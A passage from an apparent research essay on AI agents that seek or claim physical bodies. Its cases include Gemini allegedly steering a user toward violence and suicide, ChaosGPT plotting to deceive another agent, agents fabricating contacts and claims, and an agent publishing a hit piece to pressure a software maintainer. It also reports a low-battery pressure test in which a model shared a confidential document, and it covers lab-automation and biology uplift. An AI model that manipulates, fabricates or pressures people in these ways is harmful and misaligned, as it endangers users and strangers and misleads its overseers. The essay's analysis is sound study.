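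Anthropic does not know why the episode began or how the agent recovered. The view that models play characters offers a plausible explanation of both. A speaker who mentions a contract signing at a street address is much more likely to be a person than a program, so that sentence made further human details more likely. The employees' correction was evidence that the speaker was a program, but the earlier messages were still in the context, and a truthful digital shopkeeper would not have written them. The joke made the correction consistent with those messages, because an AI that somebody had tampered with could have written them. If this is right, an operator correcting such an agent should remove the false messages from its context as well as contradict them.

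Claudius's promise to deliver is hard to place among the five stages because Claudius never wrote that it wanted a body. It stated an intention that assumed a body but took no known step to obtain one. Its emails to security were real attempts to act, but they were about its confusion. The evidence is fairly good because Anthropic had little reason to invent a story that made its product look unreliable, and several employees saw the messages as they arrived. However, the company has published only excerpts.

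### Gavalas v. Google

The most serious case led to a lawsuit. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, talked with Google's Gemini, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, for several weeks in 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, alleges that Gemini, speaking as a character, sent him to seize a robot that would serve as its body. Gemini controlled no robot, vehicle or other device, and Jonathan Gavalas carried out every physical step himself. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025.

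His father sued Google and its parent company Alphabet on 4 March 2026 in a federal court in California. No court has tested his claims about what Gemini wrote, and reporting on them relies mainly on the complaint that opened the case. The complaint doesn't include full transcripts of the conversations or their context, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*.

According to the complaint, Gavalas began in August with ordinary requests about video games, shopping and travel. On 12 August he started using a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and the next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini draw on all their past conversations. Two days later he paid for a subscription that included 2.5 Pro. The father alleges that Gemini then adopted a persona his son hadn't asked for and began to address him as a romantic partner. It allegedly convinced him that it was sentient.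 Semafor's *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* reports that it allegedly also convinced him he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity".

The complaint alleges that in late September Gemini told him a humanoid robot was arriving at Miami International Airport and directed him to a nearby storage centre to intercept the truck carrying it. The character allegedly called the robot its "vessel", a word quoted in Gizmodo's *Google’s Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body*. It also allegedly told him to destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. He drove there on 29 September, armed with knives. Fortune (2026), citing the lawsuit, reports that no truck appeared and he went home.

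Two days later, Gemini allegedly sent him back to the same place, this time for a medical mannequin that it described as its physical body, kept in a storage room. He tried to get in and failed. The father alleges that Gemini then encouraged his son to end his life so that he and Gemini could be together.

Press accounts differ on the robot's role. According to the Miami Herald, the robot was going to be the character's body. In the TIME article *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, Chow (2026) writes that Gemini allegedly pushed Gavalas to destroy a robot first and then steal the mannequin that was its body. The difference may come from the alleged order to destroy the truck. This discrepancy matters for judging how consistently the character sought a body, and the full chat logs should resolve it.

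Google disputes the overall account. A spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play. Google also says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, that its models "unfortunately" aren't perfect, and that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint contains an August exchange in which Gavalas allegedly asked whether this was role play and Gemini told him it was not. Both sides could be quoting accurately. Over six weeks, a model could easily call itself an AI on some days and a captive mind on others, and calling itself an AI is also consistent with playing a sentient one.

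It is hard to establish who first proposed a body. The father alleges that his son did not request the persona, but his lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Miami Herald that Gavalas "was asking the chatbot if it was sentient". Repeated questions like this can have the same effect as the four leading messages in the earlier example, even if the person doesn't intend it. Gavalas was also going through a divorce when he talked to Gemini, and Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures moved three other models away from their usual assistant character. The sources differ on where the character's name, Xia, came from. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that the chatbot gave itself the name, while Chow, citing Edelson, writes that Gavalas called it Xia.

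None of this would make Gavalas responsible for Gemini's replies, but it means that nobody outside the case can tell whether Gemini came up with the goal itself or the goal was suggested to it. The first message in which either of them mentioned a robot, a vessel or a body, along with everything in Gemini's context at that point, would be far more informative than any of the quotations published so far.

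Persistent memory may have kept the story going. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance programme at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Chow that guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer. She named Google's decision to make Gemini's memory automatic as a possible factor. If the feature worked as the complaint describes, it would have preserved the story much as a memory file preserves an agent's goal.

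It is also unclear whether Gemini researched the alleged missions online. The Miami Herald reported that the companies and places it named were real, but a model can produce real names from its training without searching. Gemini also allegedly claimed to have run a licence plate that Gavalas photographed and matched it to a vehicle that was following him. No public evidence shows that it had access to registration records. If the allegation is accurate, this false report was more serious than an agent's false claim to have ordered a robot arm, because Gemini was telling a frightened man that his suspicions were correct.

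If the allegations are true, the goal *took effect* in the same limited sense as Truth Terminal's, because the text changed what a person did. Gemini never obtained a body, and there is no sign that the robot existed. A check on tool calls, such as OpenClaw's approval gate, would have had nothing to stop. The complaint alleges that the conversations triggered 38 internal flags for sensitive content at Google in five weeks and that the company never restricted the account.

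Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports the company's argument that the claims are really about the chatbot's output, and that product liability law was made for tangible products, not for ideas and their effect on a listener. Google also argues that the father has no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The plaintiffs replied in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", so the constitutional protection of speech doesn't cover the design choices behind them, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

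No ruling on the motion appears to be public as of early October 2026. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the factual allegations are true, so even a ruling for the family would not establish what Gemini wrote. Evidence from later in the case, above all the complete logs, would have to establish that.

### The cases compared

The table adds two cases from earlier sections, openclaw-builder's camera and Dave Valdman's question to Claude 3 Opus. The stage each case reached is best read alongside who proposed the body, because the two agents that controlled a physical device got it from a person. openclaw-builder's wish might have been its own, but the agent only wrote it down.

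| Case and model | Who first proposed a body | What the model researched | Furthest stage | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT pin display: Claude Opus 4.5 on OpenClaw | Clarke | The display's code; no web research reported | Took effect: it moved the pins. Assigned goal | Good for the movements, with video and witnesses; weak for the agent's reasons |
| WIRED robot arm: OpenClaw agent, model unclear | Knight | Unclear | Took effect: it gripped objects and trained a second model. Assigned goal | Fairly good: a journalist's first-hand account, but a single trial |
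| Plante's robot: Claude, version unclear | Plante, after a video and another agent's list | Parts within her budget, perhaps from memory | Researched at most; Plante bought the parts. Suggested goal | Weak: one user's recollection |
| Project Vend: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Nobody; the agent claimed to have one | Nothing known | Stated: it promised to deliver in person. It claimed a body and did not seek one | Fairly good: the developer's own report, with excerpts only |
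| Gavalas v. Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disputed; the father alleges that his son did not ask for the persona | Unclear; it allegedly named real companies and places | Allegedly took effect through a person, who carried out every physical step; no body obtained | Untested allegations with selected quotations; Google disputes them |
| Question to Claude 3 Opus | Valdman | Nothing | Barely stated. Suggested goal | Weak: one published answer |
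| openclaw-builder's camera: OpenClaw agent, model unclear | Unclear | Nothing known about cameras | Stated. Suggested or self-generated | Weak: the agent's own log, without its persona file or earlier context |

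## What online research adds, and the case of synthetic biology

Few of these cases include a record of what the model looked up. Such records would help, because searching is often how a model gets from a wish like "I want a body" to a specific product, a price and someone to contact.

### How search results change a goal

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on exploration by agents, gives the standard description of how an agent chooses its next action:

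a_t ~ π(· | H_t, g)

The agent samples its next action, a_t, from a probability distribution π that depends on its goal g and its history H_t, which contains everything it has observed and done so far. A search adds its results to the history, so they can affect every later action in the run.

This formula keeps the goal, g, separate from the history, which suits an assigned goal. But an agent that decides for itself that it wants a body has no separate g. Its goal is a sentence in the history, which also contains the search results, and those results can change the goal.

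Online research makes an agent's goal specific. An agent that wants "a body" has nothing to order until a search or two turns up a particular robot arm from a particular shop. It will probably choose from the first few results, so a vague goal could become the goal of buying a $240 kit mainly because the kit's maker ranks well in search engines.

Search results can also strengthen or weaken the goal, depending partly on the query. An agent that searches for "how can an AI get a body" will mostly find pages whose writers assume that an AI could have one, perhaps including posts by other agents that want one. In terms of the character formula, these pages are more evidence for the longing character. A page of motor specifications is closer to the technical requests that kept models near the assistant in the study by Lu and colleagues. That study measured the effect of user messages rather than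 search results, so this is a guess, but an agent that reads enough about motors may end up writing a buyer's guide instead of pursuing its original goal.

A web page can replace an agent's goal if it contains instructions and the model follows them. Szeider told agents in the system prompt not to mistake a website's content for their prompt, although the agents could not browse the web.

The effect may not last beyond the run, because the agent keeps only what it saves. It could research the same robot arm every day, or save "the arm costs $240" without recording which page the price came from.

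Researchers could measure the effect of the search by restarting an agent many times from the same saved context, with real search results in some runs and results about an unrelated subject in others. If the agent expressed the wish more often after the real results, the search would have strengthened it.

### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT, an early agent, shows how searching the web can make a goal more specific without making it more achievable. In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model make plans and search the web, gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent as a modified Auto-GPT running on GPT-3.5. The user posted a video and set the agent to run until it achieved its goals.

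The agent began by looking for the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism quotes its three-step plan, which was to search Google, "write an article on the topic" and include the weapons in its long-term planning. Writing an article is a very common use of search results, though an odd step for an agent trying to destroy humanity.

According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT's search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. The agent decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second agent to help with the research, but the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming, but this didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching alone. When Vice reported on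 the experiment, it had produced only two tweets, on an account with 19 followers, and nothing more serious seems to have followed.

The search gave the agent, whose goal was to "destroy humanity", the name of a bomb but no way to get one. Its next step depended on its tools, which included a Twitter account. This was an assigned goal that reached *attempted*, and the tweets had no effect beyond being posted.

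Agents can now do much more with what they find online. Willison (2026) criticised an OpenClaw agent that publicly attacked a person's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* describes a security test in which Claude struggled to reach its simulated target, found a real company online and broke into that company's systems instead.

### Synthetic biology as a subject

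Synthetic biology is the engineering of living cells and their components, for example to make a microbe produce a drug. An agent that writes that it wants a body could easily come across the subject, since living tissue can move and sense. The subject is sensitive because some of the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus.

No public first-hand record seems to exist of an agent that researched synthetic biology for an aim of its own. Anyone who claims to have seen this should be able to give the prompt, the model, the searches and the agent's last action. It may well have happened without anyone publishing it, because biology is a popular subject. One of Szeider's agents spent a whole run on an algorithm inspired by ant colonies. But none of the 30 projects that agents chose in AI Digest's free weeks was about biology.

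An agent that did look for a living body would soon find xenobots, tiny clumps of frog skin and heart cells whose shapes come partly from an algorithm. In Scientific American, Sam Kriegman, one of the researchers, compares a xenobot to a wind-up toy because it has no external control. A language model therefore couldn't steer one, and it couldn't make one by itself either. In The Scientist's *From Code to Creature*, the biologist Douglas Blackiston says the work involves such fine manipulation that it is sometimes closer to craftsmanship than to science.

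An agent might also find a product that it could connect to. A self-published article on HackerNoon describes how its author rented access to a dish of living human neurons from the company Cortical Labs and linked it to a language model. An agent with the goal "I want a living body" could therefore find a company that rents out neurons with a single search. But in this case a person had the idea, rented the dish and wrote the connecting software.

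### Telling a plan from curiosity

Suppose an operator finds three searches in her agent's transcript: "how do muscle cells contract", "xenobots" and "neurons grown on a chip". The searches would look the same whether the agent was looking for a body for itself, following up a news story or helping her daughter with homework.

The agent's next actions are more informative. In the table below, where all the numbers are again invented, one in every thousand agents with such searches plans to act on them. Each further sign multiplies the odds, as the four leading messages did in the earlier example.

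| Sign | How many times as likely with a plan | Probability of a plan so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biology searches only | – | 0.1% |
| The agent returns to the subject in many sessions | 5 | 0.5% |
| It writes to a laboratory or supplier | 20 | 9% |
| It tries to place an order | 50 | 83% |

The last figure is probably too high, because these signs also overlap. Still, it makes sense for an operator to worry much less about a hundred searches than about one purchase.

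Returning to a subject is weak evidence because there are more mundane explanations. Nachkov and colleagues' agent, for example, repeated tasks that it had failed to record. A line in a heartbeat note could also make an agent return to a subject.

According to Bau Lab's guide, an agent typically has an email account, a browser and a social media presence after a week, so these are weak evidence of a plan. An account with a laboratory supplier is stronger evidence, unless the operator runs a laboratory and ordering supplies is the agent's job.

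### From reading to laboratory work

To act on what it has read, an agent needs materials, equipment and someone who can use them. Many companies that make custom DNA also screen both the order and the customer. All of this involves other people, who can ask questions or refuse, and it leaves records outside the agent's own files.

The best evidence on the skill part comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the web, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial mainly measured how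 many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With language models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Researchers' assumption for the core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |

The models didn't measurably help people finish the core sequence, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did get further on average, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74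 to 2.62. The models therefore seem likely to provide a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This makes sense if much of the skill is in handling cells and judging by eye whether they are healthy, which is easier to learn from video than from text. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required working with DNA sequences, and novices would have had trouble noticing.

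An agent cannot do laboratory work itself, so it would have to direct a person. The trial is the closest available test of how far a willing but untrained helper would get, and Hong and colleagues had already found a laboratory and obtained the materials. An agent might do better than these models did, because it could check on its helper instead of waiting for questions.

The models are also from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Newer models are better, at least at design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10% to 15% typical of such work. This could help an agent with the computational work, but someone still has to make the protein.

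### GPT-5 and the automated laboratory

Robots can do some of this work. In 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They gave the model the goal of making a standard test protein more cheaply through cell-free protein synthesis, which, as Scientific American explains, runs a cell's protein-making machinery in a mixture outside the cell. GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, the robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round, just as search results go back to an agent doing online research.

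OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives lower totals of 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

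GPT-5 had no internet access in the project's first three rounds. Before the fourth, the team gave it a browser, a computer for data analysis and the paper that described the previous record, and its results improved sharply. But the team also improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave the model more detailed measurements, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from reading. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients important to the earlier record before it saw the paper. A copy run in the same round without the browser or the paper would have been a useful comparison.

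GPT-5 also kept suggesting ingredients that the laboratory didn't stock. Smith and colleagues had it rank them, then bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to its list. Szeider's agents never requested new capabilities, but GPT-5 often requested materials because they would help with its assigned goal. The people who supplied them wanted the same result.

People also prepared and loaded the chemicals, fixed problems with the liquids and wrote software that checked whether the robots could physically carry out each design, though not whether the design was a good idea. Ginkgo's founders say in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting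 AI with all of the gains. The result covers only one protein, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when the radio report came out in June 2026.

An agent with its own goal would have to find people willing to do all this, or a company that sells it as a service. Adaptyv, which has an automated laboratory, invites people and agents to submit protein designs online for testing. An agent that placed an order there would move from *researched* to *attempted*, and the company would have a copy of the design.

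## Where attempts fail and where they reach the outside world

When an agent orders a protein design or a robot arm, it has only issued a tool call. To receive anything, it needs permission to act, an account that the seller accepts, money and the cooperation of whoever receives the order. To use a robot, it also needs some physical skill. Even then, its own mistakes can make the attempt fail.

If an agent has a 70% chance of getting past each of the six barriers, and the chances are independent, it has a 12% chance of getting past them all. If a person lends it an account, pays and does the physical work, only three barriers remain and its chance rises to 34%. These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why every agent that got to control a device had a willing person helping it.

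### Permissions, accounts and money

An instruction can stop an agent even when no software enforces it. In December 2025, staff told the agents in the AI Village not to write to anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents then built a web form where people could ask for help, emailed Binksmith for approval and spent the afternoon checking for his answer. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), no answer came, and the agents ended the week writing handover notes.

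Sometimes agents are held back by a barrier that exists only in their own notes. For weeks in early 2026, the Village agents believed that only an administrator could publish a website from their folders on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI Digest reports that one agent then noticed a comment in which staff explained that whoever had created a folder could publish from it. The agents' handbook was online within minutes.

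Websites also try to keep bots out. In summer 2025, when the Village agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise shop, o3 got stuck on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles many sites use to check for humans, while trying to open its shop. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and staff corrected, mentions that the agents had Binksmith's personal details to use for human verification. A site can also accept an agent's account and then hide its posts. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro found that two agents' GitHub accounts were invisible to anybody who wasn't logged in, so other agents had to copy and resubmit those two agents' work.

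Agents have been slow to earn money. Claude Opus 4 won the shop competition with a profit of $126 after about three weeks, according to AI Village's review of 2025, and Gemini made $22 from four sales. The agents had earlier raised about $2,000 for charity with help from viewers in the chat, but donors were giving to a good cause, so this is weak evidence of what an agent could raise for itself. At one point, o3 hallucinated that it had a budget.

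### Other people's consent

In February 2026, AI Digest gave the Village agents the goal of getting a park cleaned. The agents posted formal requests for human helpers at two parks, and AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that nobody responded over the next several days. San Francisco's parks department replied but asked for three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the event there.

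People helped more readily when they came across a project and liked it. In June 2025, Larissa Schiavo saw a tweet about a story that the Village agents had written and volunteered to read it aloud at their live event. Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* describes "a few very peculiar email exchanges" and an audience of 20-odd people. Plante, who bought the parts for Claude's robot, was also interested before the model produced any output.

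### Physical skill

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve general-purpose models could use a robot when given one. The tests covered several robot bodies and methods of control, from setting the force on each joint to steering a robot that could already walk. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest composite score, 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 the lowest, 0.115. The composite is a normalised average across bodies and tasks, not a success rate, and it excludes the tests in which a model steered a walking robot.

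The individual results are easier to interpret.

| Task and method of control | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid: standing up from the floor | No model succeeded once |
| Simulated arm: kitchen tasks, with the model choosing every movement | 0% to 5.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| The same arm, plus a cursor that reports which object it is on and how far away that is | Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks |
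| Simulated robot dog: navigation, with a ready-made walking controller | Best score 54 out of 100 |
| Real robot dog: one loop around an office | Every model failed |

Legged robots are hard for language models to control in large part because the models are too slow. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while a model produces one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation each time the model was writing. Their results for joint-by-joint control of legged robots are therefore a best case. An arm fixed to a table is a much more realistic first body for an agent because it doesn't fall over when its controller is slow.

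A ready-made controller helped the models a lot. But on the standard kitchen tasks, every model did worse with the controller than the controller did alone, because the models kept overruling its good suggestions. On three new tasks that the controller couldn't do at all, some models occasionally succeeded. An agent looking for a body would therefore do better with one that can already move without the agent's help.

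Connecting to a robot has become much easier than moving one. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, with only one team allowed to use Claude. Before the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone couldn't work out how to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, its total time averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without.

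Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. A researcher had also plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. The comparison mostly shows that writing code to connect to a robot's camera and sensors is no longer much of a barrier.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simpler body. Andon Labs, which helped run Claudius's shop, had the models drive a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray, using commands such as "rotate" and "dock". The robot had to deliver butter, a job divided into six tasks, and each model tried every task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts, while people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%. Every model failed all five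 attempts at one task, in which the person waiting for the butter had left their desk.

While the company was still setting up this test, the robot's battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, and the program kept sending the model the same instruction to dock. The model's first replies sensibly recommended checking the dock. After about twenty failures, it announced that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", quoted the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and called for a robot exorcism. It then wrote a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

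The episode is weak evidence that the AI was afraid of dying, because docking was an assigned goal and the text reads as parody, including invented theatre reviews. A flat battery would have stopped only the robot, since the model runs on a company's servers. Each failed attempt left more jokes in the context, which made another joke the most likely continuation. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure, but its responses didn't escalate beyond that.

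The incident gave them the idea of using a low battery to pressure a model. They offered to fix the charger if the model shared an image of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused but described where the laptop was. Running the same requests with a full battery would show whether the low battery made any difference.

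All of these measurements may already be out of date. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that the usual limits are "starting to melt away" with newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, and that any robot with an internet connection could soon become a tool for them. He bases this on recent demonstrations, and still expects slow responses and poor reliability to cause problems for now. If he is right, an agent will be able to act physically by getting access to someone else's robot, without buying one.

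### The agent's own errors

Many attempts fail because the agent gets something wrong and then believes its own report of it. During the free week in February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers from the park clean-up. The contact list did not exist in the agents' systems, and their accounts couldn't send email to outsiders. Only 13 people had signed up, so the figure of 34 was probably wrong.

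In the same week, several agents found pull requests (PRs, or proposals to change shared code) that appeared in their own records but whose GitHub pages returned an error. They called these "ghost PRs". Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported adding Section 46 to the handbook, not noticing that the upload had failed. Other agents spent the last minutes of the day confirming that the section was missing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 uploaded it successfully the next day.

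Other agents can also believe a false report. While organising the live event in June 2025, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. According to AI Village's review, the list never existed, but every other agent believed the claim and they lost more than eight hours because of it. A purchase could go wrong in the same way if one agent falsely writes that the arm is on its way and the others start planning what to do with it.

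These false reports rarely seem to be lies. AI Village's staff searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. The search could only find agents that wrote down what they were doing, so 64 is a minimum. More often, an agent filled a gap with plausible placeholder data and later forgot that the data was fake.

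### A plea from a "trapped" AI

During the shop competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, blamed the software and gradually concluded that its computer was broken. It emailed the staff's help desk but ignored the reply. On 9 July 2025 it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post text. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* reproduces part of the message. Gemini wrote that it was "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and that it hoped somebody from AI Digest would see the message.

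In the text, Gemini asks for technical support so that it can go on selling T-shirts, although the title suggests an AI that wants its freedom. It had been assigned the goal, but publishing a plea was its own idea. In a later post, *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, Carrigan wonders whether this was the first well-documented case of a model posting a public message without being told to. It may be, although the agents had a general instruction to run a shop, which involves a lot of posting.

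The plea had a small effect, since it reached readers. Staff stepped in the next day and found that the computer was working and Gemini was clicking in the wrong places. It isn't clear that the plea brought them, because Gemini had already been in touch with the help desk. Gemini was also not as badly stuck as it believed, since by the editors' count its shop had been open for about six days when it published the message.

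The same agent developed a more elaborate version of this belief a year later. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to prove that an intelligent enemy was operating through its computer. On 22 June 2026, staff assigned the other agents to help it. The other agents argued with it, suggested playing a game instead and urged it not to take down its firewall. After nine minutes it accepted that everything worked. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) adds that it ran network tests that disproved its theory. The correction was still in its memory a week later. It kept misclicking but now blamed bugs instead of an enemy.

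### The thank-you emails

In the week of Christmas 2025, AI Digest told the Village agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could. Under their instructions, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but roughly one qualified, since they had received only one confirmed positive reply, from somebody with a chair-caning business.

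Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one of these emails to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, then wrote and sent the email in several short sessions lasting about six minutes. It checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember when he had last been this angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote back "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't kind.

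The agents' pursuit of this assigned goal affected people who had never agreed to take part. The agents had replaced the goal with one that was easier to measure, because they could check which emails they had sent but couldn't make anyone grateful. AI Digest changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Willison first thought this a poor substitute for taking away their email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere, so AI Digest needed the instruction anyway.

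In an earlier round of emails, over two weeks that autumn, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists while pursuing assigned goals about poverty and a web game. Most of the messages contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Errors like the made-up addresses limit an agent's effect on strangers, so a more competent agent that still invented claims would reach more people.

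### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews such proposals, closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed gatekeeping and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

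In the Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh argues that the agent acted autonomously and tried to shame him into accepting its code. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that a person could also easily prompt it to. Shambaugh later reported on the blog that the operator had come forward.

The agent's goal was to get its code accepted. The simplest explanation is that its operator assigned that goal, though agents with free time also often choose to write software. It is harder to tell where the attack came from. The agent may have thought of it independently, it may have been prompted by a line in its persona file about standing up for itself, or the operator may have asked for it.

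The post certainly affected Shambaugh, though there is no sign that it got the code accepted. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* reports that he gave up a good deal of privacy by telling his story, and that some news coverage of it attributed quotations to him that an AI had made up.

### The park clean-up

The most useful outdoor result of any of these agents' work was a cleanup on Saturday 14 February 2026, when five people collected six 30-gallon bags of rubbish at Devoe Park in the Bronx. AI Digest had assigned the agents this goal the Monday before. They chose the park because it had drawn 260 complaints about litter. They then wrote articles, made a sign-up form with great difficulty and recruited ten volunteers for the site. Two days before the event, Gemini 3 Pro found that their documents gave the address of a different park, three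 miles away.

People did much of the organising as well as the lifting. A volunteer named Alice spread the word on Tumblr, planned to bring a group of four and cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative before the main event. Volunteers arranged among themselves on GitHub when to meet. Still, at least one of those who signed up for the San Francisco park mentioned an article by the agents as the reason, so the agents did cause some of this. (Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the following week credits "months of AI planning". It was five days.)

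### Hiring people

An agent could get round several barriers by paying a person to act for it. The software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched a website for this, RentAHuman, in February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* quotes its home page: "AI needs your body". People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can hire them to take photos, make deliveries or attend events. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the site releases payment only once the agent accepts proof such as a photo.

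Futurism's *Boss Moves* found RentAHuman advertising more than 470,000 people for hire, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) later reported over 776,000 sign-ups, both by the site's own count. These figures count people offering to work, not jobs completed. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that when the site claimed 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. According to Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the site had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, so this figure too may have little to do with completed jobs.

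There is much less evidence of paid work. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. Futurism describes a Wired writer, Reece Rogers, who offered himself at $20 an hour, well below the default of $50, and at first heard from nobody. These may be the same trial, so it is safer to count them once. Landes mentions a $40 job collecting a parcel that attracted 30 applicants, none of whom had completed it. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, draws on an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit and flatly rejects the idea that agents were managing human labour at scale.

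People also post many of the jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on the site and found that 99, about a third, came through the channels meant for software. That is only a rough estimate of how many came from agents, because a person can post jobs with an ordinary script and an agent can fill in a web form. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, so most of its goals would be assigned to it. An agent that had a wallet and wanted a body could use the service, but none of these accounts describes one that did.

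### Assigned goals and the agent's own wishes

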